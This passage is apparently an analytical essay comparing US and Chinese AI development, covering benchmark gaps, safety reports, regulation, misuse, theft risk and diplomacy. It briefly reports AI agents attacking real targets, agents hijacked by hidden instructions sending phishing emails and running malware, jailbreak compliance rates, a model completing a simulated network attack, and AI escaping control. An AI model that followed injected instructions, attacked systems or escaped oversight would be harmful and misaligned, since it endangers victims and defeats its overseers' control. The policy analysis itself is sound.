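Governments can legislate for all their firms at once, but they can also reverse themselves, as the United States did when Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing. US policy could change again after the 2028 presidential election. China's leaders can change course without an election, as they did in late 2022 when they abandoned strict Covid controls within a few weeks after defending them for almost three years. Jones and Olken's finding that rulers matter most where institutions are weak suggests that a lot could depend on who rules China when much more powerful AI is developed. In either country, today's policy is a poor guide to what the government would do then.

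Neither country is likely to have advanced AI to itself, so the realistic comparison is between a world where the United States is some months ahead and one where China is.

### The case for keeping China behind

In the September essay that called for pacing, Amodei agreed with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Amodei argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of misalignment that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

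The US government takes a similar position. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump has written that whoever wins AI, wins.

Amodei concludes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. The lead therefore limits how much time they can gain for safety research. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differ largely because they rely on different tests. On a well-known public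 test of software engineering, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%.

CAISI combined nine such tests using a method from educational testing, which estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

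GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's ability scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200-point rise triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI has an interest in showing an American lead, but it committed to the tests in advance and also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

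An eight-month lead would not give American companies the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. They could stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16 before China caught up, but either way they would give up only eight months of progress. They could gain more time only by enlarging the lead or getting China to slow down too. The US government is trying to enlarge the lead. Days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

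American companies may be able to delay for longer than their lead before falling behind, because Chinese developers partly follow them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's output) may help explain the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Chinese progress depends on copying American models, slower progress in the United States would also slow China.

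### Who is more likely to lose control?

If both countries eventually build AI that could escape human control, the order in which they do it may matter less than how careful each of them is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers would lose control with a probability of 10% and Chinese developers with a probability of 20%. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one country loses control is

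1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

whichever goes first. An American lead lowers the total only if Americans use it to change something. If they gave Chinese developers methods that cut the Chinese risk to 10%, the total would fall to 19%. If they hurried to stay in front and raised their own risk to 15%, it would rise to 32%. This calculation leaves out the hope that a well-controlled American system could defend everyone against a later Chinese one, which is one of the better reasons for wanting the United States to be first.

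Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing these risks fits poorly with the events of 2026, when agents from all three leading American companies attacked real targets. A Chinese developer's lack of published incidents would be weak evidence that it was safer.

Chinese developers have published much less about safety. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. But she thinks leading Chinese companies have become more serious about safety in recent weeks. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.ai carried out security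 reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.

These are real changes, though they mostly concern individual models around the time of release. METR's team at Anthropic has continuing access to the company's internal work, and no Chinese company is known to allow anything similar. Publishing a test also doesn't show that a company would delay a model that failed it.

Chinese researchers were working on the problem well before this. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and international cooperation, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before its May 2024 report. It identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them. But Chinese industry associations were mainly concerned with content and data security. More recently, according to Thorbecke, a Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading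 open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape control.

We can't tell from paper counts whether developers use the research, but at least some people in China do seem to take loss of control seriously. Thorbecke adds that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because autonomous machines could threaten its rule. Based on public evidence, American companies are probably still better prepared, but the gap is smaller than Amodei implies and may be shrinking.

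### Rules in the two countries

China regulates AI models more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for reasons other than safety. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". Under an accompanying technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer. A model could pass that test and still deceive its developer or help someone steal a password.

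The 2023 rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, where loss of control may first occur. In September 2026 the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which adds loss of control to its list of risks. The framework is a policy document, not a law, but officials have since announced plans for legislation covering AI systems from development to use.

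The US Congress has not passed a general law on catastrophic risks from AI. California's law requires the large developers it covers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The White House accord that companies joined in September adds outside evaluation, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When he met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

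A Chinese company faces stricter checks before it launches a chatbot, while a large American one has to tell the public more about how it manages catastrophic risks. The Chinese government could probably extend its checks to dangerous capabilities fairly quickly, because companies already go through them. But outsiders would find it harder to learn whether the new checks worked.

### Misuse and open models

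The best-known evidence that Chinese models are less safe is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reports September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that had nothing to do with the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

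CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has the job of advancing American leadership in AI. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to want other testers to check the gap of 86 percentage points, though not to dismiss it. The tests also covered only one Chinese company, and its models are now old. On Gray Swan's later test of resistance to hidden instructions, a model from the American company Nvidia did worse than one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a model's nationality does not determine how well it resists such attacks.

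A newer evaluation has the advantage that the British government took part. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such tasks. The model also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model initial access. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

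Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, which let people run and alter the model themselves. Better refusals offer limited protection in that case, because a user with modest skills can train them away. Moonshot seems to have recognised this, since it reduced the cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This precaution is more durable than refusals, although a determined user might restore some of the lost capability.

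For misuse, whether the leading developer releases its weights may matter more than where it is based. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while many Chinese companies have released theirs. If Chinese companies took the lead and kept releasing their best models, attackers would get the world's most capable AI at the same time as defenders, who would lose their current head start.

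But Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models openly once they were ahead. Giving a model away helps a trailing company attract users, while a company with the best model can charge for access. Alibaba has already kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. The Chinese government might also prefer not to give a militarily useful model to foreign rivals.

### From a lead to domination

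In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a Chinese lead and military domination. China would need an advantage in something that matters in war, not just a better score on a general ranking. The advantage would have to work outside the laboratory, overcome American countermeasures, reach enough units to make a difference, and last beyond the next American release. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers.

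If five such conditions each had a 60% chance of holding and were independent, all five would hold only about 8% of the time. They probably aren't, because AI that greatly accelerated research and manufacturing would make several of them more likely at once, so the true chance could be much higher. Bauschard's argument shows that a small lead on today's benchmarks wouldn't let China dominate anyone. It is weaker against the possibility that worries Amodei, which is AI that rapidly improves itself.

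Bauschard also says Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon once China has it. This criticism seems unfair, because Amodei considers the two possibilities separately and discusses military domination only for the case in which China keeps control of its AI.

The economist Jason Furman partly agrees with each side. In an interview with Sweet, he says he thinks being first matters for cybersecurity and espionage, but he also says the race has no finish line and expects the United States and China to keep copying each other's discoveries. If he is right, a lead would bring a real but temporary military advantage. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a country could do with that advantage in a few months, and nobody has good evidence on this.

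Governments could also use AI against their own citizens. China already censors the internet and watches its population closely, and better AI would make both cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. This is some evidence of political influence over the technology, although the test didn't measure how often American models repeat misleading American narratives.

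*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an American monopoly would not necessarily be safe for freedom, since it could also empower dictators at home. The paper adds that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic could refuse in public and challenge the government in court, although other companies soon took its place. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. American courts, elections and newspapers are imperfect checks, and powerful AI might weaken them, but they give Americans a better chance of stopping an abuse than Chinese citizens have. They offer much less protection to people in other countries, who can't vote out either government.

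### One Western project instead of several

Some people want to protect the American lead by merging the leading companies' work into a single project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how such a merger would affect the race and the distribution of power.

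A single project would end most of the racing among Western companies, though teams within it might still compete. It would also remove companies' incentive to look more responsible than their rivals, which can lead them to publish safety research or expose faults in one another's systems. Regulation might reduce the harm from racing while keeping those benefits.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' computing power could speed up American development and enlarge the lead, which would give the project more time to pause later. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying harder to sabotage or steal from the American one. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause, even with a large lead.

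Theft matters because a stolen model can erase a lead at once. If L is the lead in months and p the chance that China steals the model, the expected lead is

L × (1 − p)

Suppose that several companies have a lead of eight months and a 25% chance of a theft that would wipe it out. Their expected lead is six months. A single project might extend the lead to ten months, but if it attracted more serious attacks and the chance of theft rose to 40%, the expected lead would still be six. (These numbers are invented. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and doesn't know which effect would be larger.)

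Merging AI companies into one project would almost certainly concentrate power. No competitor would have similar technology, so the project would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, and fewer independent experts could notice if somebody had secretly trained the AI to serve a small group. Laws could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but whoever controlled it could later ignore them. Competition protects access more reliably, because competing companies have to sell their models to survive.

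Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be bad on balance, mainly because of this concentration of power, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain. Even if that conclusion is wrong, the analysis shows that a policy to keep the United States ahead could reduce one danger and increase another. A single project might be more secure against thieves and terrorists, but it might also make it easier for an American president to rule without opposition.

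### What fear of the other side does to restraint

A belief that the rival must not lead makes slowing down look expensive. Suppose that slowing for a month would prevent b units of harm from accidents but give the rival a probability p of taking the lead, and that a government expects D units of harm if the rival leads. It will slow down only if

b > p × D

If b is 1 and p is 5%, a government that puts D at 10 will slow down, since its expected loss from doing so is 0.5, while one that puts D at 40 will not, since its expected loss is 2. They can make different choices even if both care about accidents. Tan found that a developer has more reason to rush if it trusts its rival less than itself. The same applies to governments, and if two governments each overestimate D, both may race when neither should.

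The belief that China is racing towards superintelligence can also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China's public statements and behaviour don't yet suggest that it is racing, but that it may feel forced to start if Americans insist that a race is under way. China's government could, however, be hiding its intentions. Bauschard adds that a large American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

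Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed at their late-September meeting in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

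An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate act by the US government. A prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating, but only if the other side answers and believes it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

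The channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one check the other's progress. That may matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a slower pace only if they can detect cheating soon enough. Regular contact might build some of the trust that inspections would need, but it can't replace inspections.

The November meeting in Shenzhen went a little further. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions, regardless of competition over AI. Thorbecke called this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. According to Thorbecke, China mentioned AI in one line of its official account, saying that the countries should prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

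So far, the two governments have cooperated where neither has to give up an advantage. Both would lose if an accident started a war, whichever of them leads in AI. Slowing down would require each to accept some risk that the other pulled ahead, and neither has agreed to that. Bessent praised the agreement but said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
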